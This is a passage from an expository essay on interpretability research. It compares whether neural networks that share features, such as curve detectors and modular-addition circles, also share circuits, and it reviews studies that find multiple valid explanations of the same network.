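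Researchers therefore have to compare networks of different designs using a coarser description than the weights themselves. How coarse it can be depends on what the comparison is for. K says that early curve detectors are among the main inputs to full curve detectors, while the rival K′ introduced earlier says that nearly all the work is done by line detectors. Some descriptions preserve this difference and some do not:

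| Description of the curve circuit | Could VGG19 match it? | Would a match distinguish K from K′? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact 5×5 weights, including the bottleneck | No | Yes |
| Early curves of similar orientation excite the detector and opposing ones inhibit it | Yes, if it has both stages | Yes |
| Simpler detectors excite it at successive points along the curve | Yes | No |
| It responds to curves in one orientation | Yes | No |

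The second row gives the most useful level for comparing curve circuits. It is specific enough that a network could fail to match it, and it doesn't depend on kernel size. A shallow network might well fail to match, because its curve detectors could come straight after its edge filters, with no stage of early curve detectors for K to describe.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how closely the networks are related. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that Qwen language models of various sizes use very similar circuits to compare numbers, while models from other families use qualitatively different ones. InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 are successors of InceptionV1, so a match with either is weaker evidence of universality than a match with AlexNet or a residual network.

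### Comparing weights as a population

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, avoided the problem of different designs by using the same design throughout, a simplified VGG-type network. For each layer, they measured how the incoming weights varied across all its neurons together, rather than matching individual neurons.

They began with the spatial part of the weights. After training a network on ImageNet, they pooled the small grids of weights in each layer and found the patterns that accounted for most of the variation. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the weights' covariance, and each eigenvalue measures how much variation its pattern explains. From the second layer on, nearly the same few patterns appeared in every layer, across three kernel sizes and three image datasets. They also appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random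 labels, which has to memorise an arbitrary category for each image.

Because these spatial patterns hardly changed, Guth and Ménard built new networks in which they were fixed. Each channel passed through five of the patterns and their negatives, and training adjusted only how the channels combined. The remaining weights were easier to compare, but the channels in two networks still had no common order or axes. To line them up, Guth and Ménard found the rotation A that brought the hidden activations φ(x) of one network closest to the activations φ′(x) of the other:

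minimise the average of ‖A φ(x) − φ′(x)‖², with A a rotation or reflection

They then applied A to the next layer's weights and compared the covariances. Their similarity score is 0 when the two covariances have unrelated directions and 1 when they are as similar as expected for two sets of neurons drawn from the same distribution.

Networks that differed only in their initial weights had very similar leading eigenvectors. Networks trained on different photographs, including separate sets of ImageNet categories, did too, although the similarity faded in the deeper layers. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels resembled each other through the fifth layer. But the similarity score between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels was only about 0.2.

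This is evidence of connectivity convergence. It is also evidence that training on the same photographs is not enough to produce it, since the networks with random labels were trained on the same photographs as those with true labels. It would be worth checking whether both kinds of network have curve detectors that respond alike. If they do, those detectors would be a promising place to look for one feature with two different circuits.

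However, a covariance describes a population of neurons and says little about any one of them. Take two input features, an early curve detector and a line detector, and two layers with four neurons each:

| Neuron | Weights in layer P (curve, line) | Weights in layer Q (curve, line) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 4 | 0, −1 | −0.71, −0.71 |

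In both layers, each column of weights has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and the two columns are uncorrelated, so the layers have identical covariances. Yet every neuron in P uses only one of the two features, while every neuron in Q uses both equally. K differs from some of its rivals in whether a detector uses curves, lines or both, and this comparison would not show that difference.

Guth and Ménard do not characterise the channel eigenvectors individually. They mention earlier work in which the covariances could be enough to generate new networks that performed about as well as trained ones. If newly drawn neurons with the right covariances work almost as well, training may determine the covariances but leave the connections of individual neurons partly to chance. That would be closer to weak universality than to strong universality.

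The comparison of channel weights also used only images reduced to 32×32 pixels and a single type of network with no learned biases. InceptionV1 might behave similarly, but this method can't match its weights to VGG's unless the two networks' layers correspond.

### From shared weights to shared effects

The last step is to intervene on matched parts. Schubert and colleagues did not do this for high-low frequency detectors, but it would be fairly simple. Suppose fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other each add 1 to a detector's pre-activation. If the side-by-side account is right, silencing the fine-texture inputs should reduce the total from 2 to 1. If the detector instead relied on units that already respond to the change of texture, silencing the fine-texture units in the same layer would have much less effect. Repeating the test in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 would show whether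 detectors that fit the same description also respond the same way to the intervention.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, an ICML 2026 abstract by Thasarathan, Kowal, Fel and Derpanis, makes a more ambitious comparison that covers whole classifications. It examines how much computation two large vision models share when both recognise a rabbit. The method extends the cross-layer transcoder, a tool for tracing circuits through many layers. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers. Researchers then trace circuits in the resulting substitute for the network, which *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model".

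For each pair of models, the method learns features across layers and across models, then prunes them to find the circuit that each model uses for a class. Typically, a few hundred features remain in both models' circuits. According to the abstract, these features alone achieve 89% to 98% of the full circuit's accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features remain in only one model's circuit.

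The accuracy figures measure how much of the full circuit's performance the shared features preserve, so they depend on how good the full circuit is. As an invented example, if a model is 80% accurate and its full circuit reaches 70%, the shared features would reach between 62% and 69%. Good replacement circuits are hard to build for vision models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports that performance stays close to the original when transcoders replace only the late layers, but degrades when they replace every layer for all parts of the image. The early layers, where we would expect curve detectors, seem to cause the difficulty.

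It matters whether the training favours shared features. The abstract mentions losses that encourage sparsity and fidelity to the models' outputs, but not a reward for sharing. Sparsity could still favour sharing, because one feature that serves both models may be penalised less than two that serve one each. Joint dictionaries and crosscoders both have this kind of bias. Adding dedicated features for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do, would help check for it. If the shared circuit still kept most of its accuracy, the bias would be less of a concern.

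Cross-layer transcoders can also hide differences between circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a tiny network whose circuit is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs on all 16 input combinations without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table directly from the inputs to the answer.

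Training favors this shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little added penalty. If a second network actually used a lookup table, a joint transcoder could describe both networks with the same circuit, even though one computes the answer in two steps and the other in one. The researchers found signs of the same problem in language models, but the evidence is indirect because the true circuits are unknown.

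*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* partly answers these doubts with an intervention that transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model further. That would be difficult if the shared features had no real connection to what the second model computes. A successful transfer shows that the second model can use the imported circuit, but the model might normally recognise the same sort of object in a different way.

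The features that only one circuit keeps are more informative for the inference from F to K. A method biased towards finding shared features should tend to hide such differences, so the hundreds found in each pair are notable. The abstract attributes them to the models weighting the same concepts differently. Some could be borderline cases that pruning happened to keep in only one model. If most are genuine, the same feature can play quite different roles in how two models recognise the same class. That difference is in how later layers use a feature, whereas K is about how earlier layers produce it. In both cases, a researcher who knew only that the feature recurs could not work out its connections.

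## Examining networks that share features and compute differently

The Clock and Pizza algorithms may be a trained counterpart to the two hand-made circuits for |x|. Both perform modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face the fixed number is 12, so three hours after ten is one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with 59 as the fixed number. Many of the networks learned the same representation of numbers, as points on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks combined these points using two different algorithms.

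### Two ways to add on a circle

Each network first converts a number into a list of learned values, its embedding. Two of the directions in this embedding place the number a at the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other on the circle, and at frequency 17 each step covers 17/59 of the way round. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

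The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier study, adds the two angles:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then scores each possible answer c by how closely the point for c lines up with the result:

score = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. To compute it, the network has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, makes this possible. The transformer computes the weights for this step from the inputs, so one input can multiply another.

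The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The factor in front can be negative, which puts some of them on the opposite side of the centre, so the next step has to ignore the sign. Call the two coordinates of the average x and y, and let t = w(a+b)/2. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t,

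|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b)

Turning the axes by 45 degrees and repeating the calculation gives the same expression with a sine. Comparing the pair with the point for c then gives

score ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, as in the |x| example. With just two absolute values, the approximation is fairly rough. At t = 22.5°, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Trained networks use more terms. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 hidden units processed a single circle and together approximated a cosine very closely.

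Three pairs whose sum leaves 8 show how the scores differ:

| Pair | Clock score for 8, any frequency | Pizza score for 8, frequency 1 | Pizza score for 8, frequency 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.237 |
| 1, 7 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.659 |
| 48, 19 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.437 |

On the frequency 1 circle, 48 and 19 are almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre and every answer scores nearly zero. A little noise could then give a wrong answer the highest score. A second circle helps because the same two numbers are further from being opposite on it. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles was still 100% accurate.

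The two algorithms start from the same features and give the same answers, but their scores differ. With one frequency, the two ideal formulas correlate at 0.90 across all pairs and all possible answers, so a researcher who matched output units by correlation would probably pair them and miss the difference. The regression argument for matching weights still holds, because it requires all the features entering a layer to match and the outputs to match exactly.

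### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that can sort trained networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In an ideal Pizza network, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In an ideal Clock network, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's, and the cosine similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

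Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, the difference between the inputs. It is the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is close to zero if a − b explains most of the variation, as it should in a Pizza network.

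| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (labelled Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (labelled Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also tested the formulas directly by isolating one circle at a time in the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. This is good evidence that the network does not use the ideal Clock. The evidence that the other network does use it is weaker, because its gradient symmetricity is 33%, well above the zero an ideal Clock would give.

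Both measures capture only how the scores depend on the embeddings, not the steps in between, so a network that computed the same scores by a third method would get the same label.

### What decides which algorithm forms

The two networks in the table differ only in their attention. One computes its attention weights from the inputs, and the other fixes them all at 1, so it can only add the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of weights in proportions set by an "attention rate" from 0 to 1, and trained many networks at different rates.

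Pizza networks were most common at low attention rates and Clock networks at high ones, with a fairly clear boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher rates in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use the Pizza method on one circle and the Clock method on another.

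Someone who knew a network's design could make a good guess at its algorithm but could not be certain. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a very wide network that had full attention but qualified as a Pizza on both measures, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. In one full-attention network that they followed through training, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded.

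In the one-layer transformers, 34% met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and so did 10%, 12% and 6% of the networks with two, three and four layers. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The comparison between Clock and Pizza therefore applies only to the minority of networks that met the criterion.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

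Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers dispute the conclusion in different ways. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow one template, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of splitting a problem into smaller ones. For example, since 91 is 7 × 13, a number below 91 that has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10.

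The number 59 can't be split like this because it is prime. But a neuron with a given frequency fires for a group of answers close together on its circle, and neurons with other frequencies fire for other groups. Together, these neurons can single out the one answer that belongs to all the groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They also found that neurons in the first hidden layer were close to a sum of two cosines, one in a and one in b. In most of the settings they tried, replacing the neurons with fitted curves of this kind did not reduce accuracy.

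Networks with different wiring can fit this template. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the features it needs. Finding that a particular network fits the template would therefore not support the claim that the network multiplies its embeddings in the attention layer.

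*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and argues that the circuits do not differ much. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues took one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the hidden-layer neurons by frequency, and looked at each group's pre-activations together. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs formed a filled disc. Adding pairs of points on a circle produces this shape, whereas an ideal Clock would have produced a circle.

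The explanation lies in the phases of the neurons, which determine where on the circle each one responds most. Write a neuron's pre-activation as

N = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal, this becomes

N = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The neuron then depends on a and b only through the sum of their embeddings, so a group of such neurons forms a disc. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the group needs four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side rather than summed formed a torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and φ′ were nearly always equal or similar in those with learned attention and those with constant attention. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, these two designs were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the side-by-side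 design.

Part of this result follows from how the networks are built. Without learned attention, the first hidden layer's pre-activations are a weighted sum of the embeddings, so if the embeddings are circles, the pre-activations must form a torus or a flattened version of one, whatever the network learns. The finding about learned attention is more informative, because those networks could have multiplied their inputs and mostly did not. Some of their neurons contained an extra term in a + b, as multiplication would produce, and the researchers describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. The difference between the two attention designs was small but statistically significant.

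Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the original measures and found that neither always separates learned attention from constant attention. This alone is a weak objection, because Zhong and colleagues had found a Pizza with full attention. A more serious problem is that the side-by-side networks scored like Clocks on both measures, even though they have no attention.

Research on the weights explains how that can happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in trained two-layer networks each neuron has a single frequency, and the phase of its outgoing weights is twice that of its incoming ones. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the more general rule that the outgoing phase is the sum of the two incoming phases, φ + φ′. Suppose a network has many neurons that follow this rule and whose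 phases are spread evenly. Adding up their contributions after the ReLU gives a score for c that is proportional to

average of |cos((w(a−b) + φ − φ′)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

If the phases are equal, the first factor is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which gives the Pizza formula. If they are independent, the factor averages to a constant, which gives the Clock formula even though nothing in the network multiplied a by b. A network's scores can therefore fit the Clock formula perfectly without the network using the Clock algorithm.

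What matches depends on which networks we compare and at which stage:

| Stage | Ideal Clock and ideal Pizza | Trained networks with learned and with constant attention | Networks that add embeddings and that place them side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Both circles | Both circles | Both circles |
| First hidden layer, before the ReLU | Circle and disc | Nearly the same disc | Disc and torus |
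| Scores | Only Pizza depends on a − b | Both can depend on a − b, usually less with learned attention | Strong and weak dependence on a − b |
| Answers | Same | Same | Same |

The reply weakens Clock and Pizza as an example of entirely separate circuits, probably by a lot. The ideal Clock may be rare or absent in practice. However, the two groups used different training settings, including very different penalties on large weights, so their networks may not be fully comparable. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) still cites Clock and Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms, and proves that training a single neuron on the task does not always give it a single frequency.

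But the last column of the table still counts against step 3 of the inference. Those networks have circular embeddings and produce the same answers, and their hidden layers combine the embeddings differently. They do share the rule relating incoming and outgoing phases. A circuit account that stated only this rule would carry over from one network to the other, but an account that also said the incoming phases were equal would not. (Networks trained on group composition, a generalisation of modular addition, have led to a similar dispute.)

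### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Evidence from language models is more realistic but bears less directly on the inference. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, listed for ICLR 2026, studied number comparison in models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The Qwen models shared a circuit in which a small set of attention heads wrote the signal needed for the comparison. In models from other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

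*Beyond Patching* (2026) found a similar contrast between two much smaller models. GPT-2 Small concentrated number comparison in two attention heads. Pythia-160M used five attention heads and a component outside attention that also helped make verbs agree with their subjects.

These studies show that models can behave alike while using different circuits. Finding different circuits in models that share features would be a stronger result, because models that compare numbers equally well may represent the numbers differently. If they do, their circuits would probably differ too, and the studies would not test the premise that the same feature has the same wiring. To test it, researchers would first need to match the number features in a Qwen model with those in a model from another family, and then compare what the two models do with them.

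Models with different designs can also have similar circuits. *Towards Universality* compared transformers with Mambas, language models that process text without attention. Most features were similar in the two designs, and the Mambas' induction circuits, which continue a sequence the model has seen before, were structurally analogous to those in transformers. So the number-comparison results may be specific to that task, and they do not establish a general rule for language models.

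Neuroscientists met this problem well before interpretability researchers did. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in a lobster's stomach, in which a few types of neuron fire in a fixed order, and found that very different parameters could produce similar rhythms. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* gives the standard version of the model as three cells and seven inhibitory synapses. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes more recent simulations of circuits chosen for having the same firing order and similar timing. Seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of their allowed range. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the important parameters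 vary two- to sixfold in real crustaceans. Crabs with different parameters all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, and the differences become visible only when conditions are extreme enough to make the rhythm break down. The cells in these circuits correspond one to one, so their responses match although their connections differ. However, the cells' internal properties also vary, in a way that those of ReLU units cannot.

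### How much carries over to early vision

Modular addition has an unusual symmetry. Multiplying every number by 17 turns 3 + 5 = 8 into 51 + 26 = 18, which is also correct when we keep only the remainder after dividing by 59. The task therefore doesn't favor one frequency over another. There are 29 distinct frequencies, so a network with three circles can use any of 3,654 combinations. Photographs are much less symmetrical. Exchanging large curves for small ones, or curves for textures, would change the statistics of the images, so different training runs are more likely to settle on the same features.

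Convolution restricts the solutions further. A curve detector in InceptionV1 has to build its response from whatever the previous layers detect in a small window. Apart from a normalisation step, the network has no operation that multiplies activations, so the contrast between multiplying and averaging has no close counterpart here. But the disc and torus networks also lacked multiplication, and they differed because their inputs reached the hidden layer in different ways. Edges and lines also reach the curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet and VGG19 by quite different routes. On this evidence, we should expect more agreement between two training runs of InceptionV1 than between InceptionV1 and AlexNet.

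Later layers may also constrain a curve detector more than the task constrains a modular addition network. A modular addition network only has to give the right answer the highest score, whether that score is 1 or 0.24. A curve detector feeds into units that detect circles, spirals and object boundaries, which may all depend on how strongly it responds and how quickly its response weakens as the curve turns. If they do, its responses can vary less, and so can the weights that produce them.

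Modular addition, however, has only 3,481 input pairs, so researchers can test every one, and the networks still compute the sums differently. Researchers can't test curve detectors on every image, and lines and curves are correlated in photographs, which could make it unclear how much of a detector's input comes from each.

The weight comparisons by Guth and Ménard and by Schubert and colleagues suggest that the constraints in vision are fairly strong, but neither covered the wiring of curve detectors specifically. Modular addition is therefore more useful for showing that the premise can fail than for estimating how often it fails for curves.

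It also suggests a test that takes little work. Zhong and colleagues found that one aspect of the input, a − b, affects one algorithm's scores but not the other's. For curves, a researcher could draw an arc once as a smooth line and once as a few short, straight strokes along the same path. A detector that relies on line detectors should respond almost as strongly to the strokes as to the smooth line, while one that relies on early curve detectors should respond less to the strokes. The strokes would have to be long enough for the early curve detectors to register them as straight. Measuring the ratio of the two responses in InceptionV1, AlexNet and VGG19 would require matching only the curve detectors across the networks. A large difference in this ratio between networks would be a reason to doubt that K describes them all.

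## Choosing between rival accounts of the same network

Applying InceptionV1's weights layer by layer reproduces every activation exactly, so in a sense researchers already have a complete and correct account of how the network detects curves, but it is far too long to understand. K is short because it leaves out most of the weights, and any rival would have to do the same. Researchers who disagree about the circuit are therefore disagreeing about which simplification is right.

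Two simplified accounts of a network can leave out different things and still pass the same tests. Nobody knows how many such rivals K has, but researchers can count every account that passes if the network is small enough.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each explanation of the network had two parts: an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the location of the units whose activations represent the gates' values. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they gave different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

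Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. The first started with circuits. They listed every subnetwork that connected the inputs to the output, ran each one with everything else deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit they kept, they then looked for every way of labelling its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations.

In one approach, researchers started with a candidate algorithm and looked for units in the network that could hold its intermediate values. To test a location, they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen units' activations with those from a second input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. A location passed only if every such swap gave the predicted result.

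| Part of the explanation | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Circuit | 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly |
| Interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Algorithm | Both of the two candidates tested passed |
| Location of an algorithm | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

A smaller invented example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose two hidden units compute 2a + b and a + 2b. The later layers add these values and map totals of 0, 3 and 6 to outputs of 0, 1 and 0, with straight lines in between.

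| Inputs a, b | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

We can read a unit as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off and counting anything above it as 1. With both cut-offs at 1.5, the units hold a and b, and the later layers do all the computation. With a cut-off of 0.5 for the first unit and 2.5 for the second, the first unit computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Swapping these two cut-offs makes the first unit compute AND and the second compute OR. All three readings fit every row of the table.

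Swapping activations is a harder test. While the network processes 0, 0, we give the first unit the value it has on 0, 1. The total becomes 1 and the output becomes 1/3. If the first unit holds a, which is 0 in both inputs, the output should stay at 0, and if it computes OR, the output should become 1. The result is closer to the first prediction. But if we also give the second unit its value from 1, 0, the output becomes 2/3, even though a and b should both still be 0 under the first reading. None of the three readings passes every swap.

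Swaps can rule out interpretations that ordinary activations can't. But two different algorithms passed every swap test on the XOR network, so the tests did not narrow the explanations to one.

The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on a range of logic gates, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits went from 38, with two units in each hidden layer, to 910,000, with five. No network had just one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, which had three units each.

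These counts probably exaggerate the number of substantially different mechanisms, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the choice to one, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an account that also differs in other ways.

One result is more encouraging for the curve detector explanation. The number of possible explanations for each logic gate fell as networks were trained to compute more gates at once, up to about four. Many later units in InceptionV1 use the curve detectors, and this may restrict the possible explanations of the detectors in a similar way.

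### Different searches in larger models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a circuit repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the study that named phantom specialisation, did this for sequence copying. The search starts with the whole model. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value that connection carries on a corrupted input, and permanently removes the connection if the output barely changes.

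The 75 circuits looked quite different from one another. In the largest of the five Pythia models, circuits found with tokens of different frequencies shared an average of 37% of their combined connections. Circuits found with tokens of the same frequency shared only 39%, which means much of the variation came from the search itself.

However, the circuits shared most of the connections that mattered for performance. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This figure depends on the threshold of three, since the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71%.

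Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two routes used different components. The circuits for the two routes overlapped by only 21%, and adding the connections specific to one route did not help the other.

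Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something, and varied the analysis instead of the tokens. The analyses used different options from published software, including different search methods, types of ablation, measures of success and rules for choosing a circuit's size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

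Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Among the analyses that produced a circuit, the most common result was a widely spread circuit mostly in the early layers (41%), followed by a sparse circuit mostly in the late layers (28%).

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable despite these differences. Interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

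| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Token frequency, with three searches for each condition | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuit size | Fairly similar within each model | From 10 to 10,000 of 32,491 connections |
| Typical overlap | 37% to 80%, depending on the model | 4% |
| Agreement on which examples are right | 78% to 93%, excluding the smallest model | 60% |

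Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, their descriptions differed in 27% of pairs instead of 73%. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A circuit that can't do the task is not a serious rival account of how the model does it. Makou and colleagues fixed the search method and set a size threshold for each model, and every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

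Size can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. But Makou and colleagues' agreement figures may not be much better once we allow for chance. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time will agree on 79% of examples if their mistakes are unrelated. If they are each right 96% of the time, they will agree on 92%. Average accuracy in the four larger Pythia models ranged from 88% to 96%, so agreement of 78% to 93% is about what unrelated mistakes would produce.

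The two studies' conclusions may therefore differ less because of the data than because of how each defines "interchangeable". Two circuits that each solve 95% of examples and fail on a different 5% are close substitutes for most purposes, even if their kappa is near zero. Their mistakes might come mainly from the corrupted activations that replace everything outside each circuit. Mahale's comparison also requires scoring both circuits on the same prompts, and the random seed in that study determined which prompts were sampled.

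Makou and colleagues have better evidence from swapping activations inside the full model, a test that does not depend on the extracted circuits. In the four larger models, they replaced the internal state for one sequence with the state for another sequence made of rarer or more common tokens. The output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, which is good evidence that one mechanism handles both rare and common tokens.

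On balance, a difference between two lists of connections is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, at least when both lists come from the same method and both circuits work. Mahale's results are more worrying for anyone who relies on a single published analysis such as K, which one team produced by starting from the largest expanded weights. A team that started from ablations might have listed different parts.

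Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons in three small language models. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This usually changed the model's answer to the first step's answer, for example from Scar to Simba. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

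Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

Arithmetic probably explains part of this pattern. Suppose four inputs each add 1 to a detector's pre-activation. If the bias is −2.5, the total is 1.5, and removing any two inputs silences the detector, so two separate pairs can each silence it. If the weights stay the same but the bias is −1.5, the total is 2.5 and silencing the detector requires removing three inputs, but any two sets of three must overlap. Ablation tests of the curve circuit should therefore include strong curves as well as faint ones, because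 a faint curve leaves the detector so close to its threshold that removing almost any input would silence it.

### Recurrence as a tie-breaker

If K and a rival account, K′, fit InceptionV1 equally well, one could check both against other trained networks and prefer whichever also fits them. This is a better argument than the one from recurring features because it compares circuits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K and K′ start at even odds. A researcher examines four other networks in which tests can distinguish the two accounts, and all four work as K describes. Assume that InceptionV1 is no more unusual than any of the four, and that every proportion of K-type networks was equally likely at the start. Laplace's rule of succession then gives K a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) in InceptionV1, or odds of 5 to 1. These four networks multiply the odds by 5, whereas the four with matching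 features in the earlier example multiplied them by only 1.24.

For recurrence to support K over K′, K has to recur and K′ has to fail in the same networks, and the search must not favour K. The tests also need to distinguish the two accounts in the other networks but not in InceptionV1. That could happen if, for instance, InceptionV1's bottleneck mixed lines and early curves so thoroughly that nobody could silence one without affecting the other, while a network without a bottleneck kept them separate. But a test that works in AlexNet will usually also work in InceptionV1, where it provides direct evidence about the circuit in question.

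The tie-breaker also fails if both accounts fit network after network, because the odds then stay where they started.

A biased search can be harder to notice. Suppose a researcher looks for units in the layer below that resemble early curves and reads their weights to the full curve detectors, but never measures the contribution of lines. This search might report K in 95% of networks that use K and in 80% of networks that use K′. Each report would then multiply the odds of K over K′ by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Even if InceptionV1 and the four other networks were known to work the same way, reports of K from all four others would only about double the odds. A single report from a fair search that wrongly reported K in only 5% of K′ networks would multiply them by 19.

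Preferring the account that fits the most networks also favors vague accounts. The looser descriptions of the curve circuit compared earlier would fit more networks than K does, but that doesn't make them better descriptions of InceptionV1. The tie-breaker is fair only between accounts that are about equally detailed.

### Two accounts of group composition

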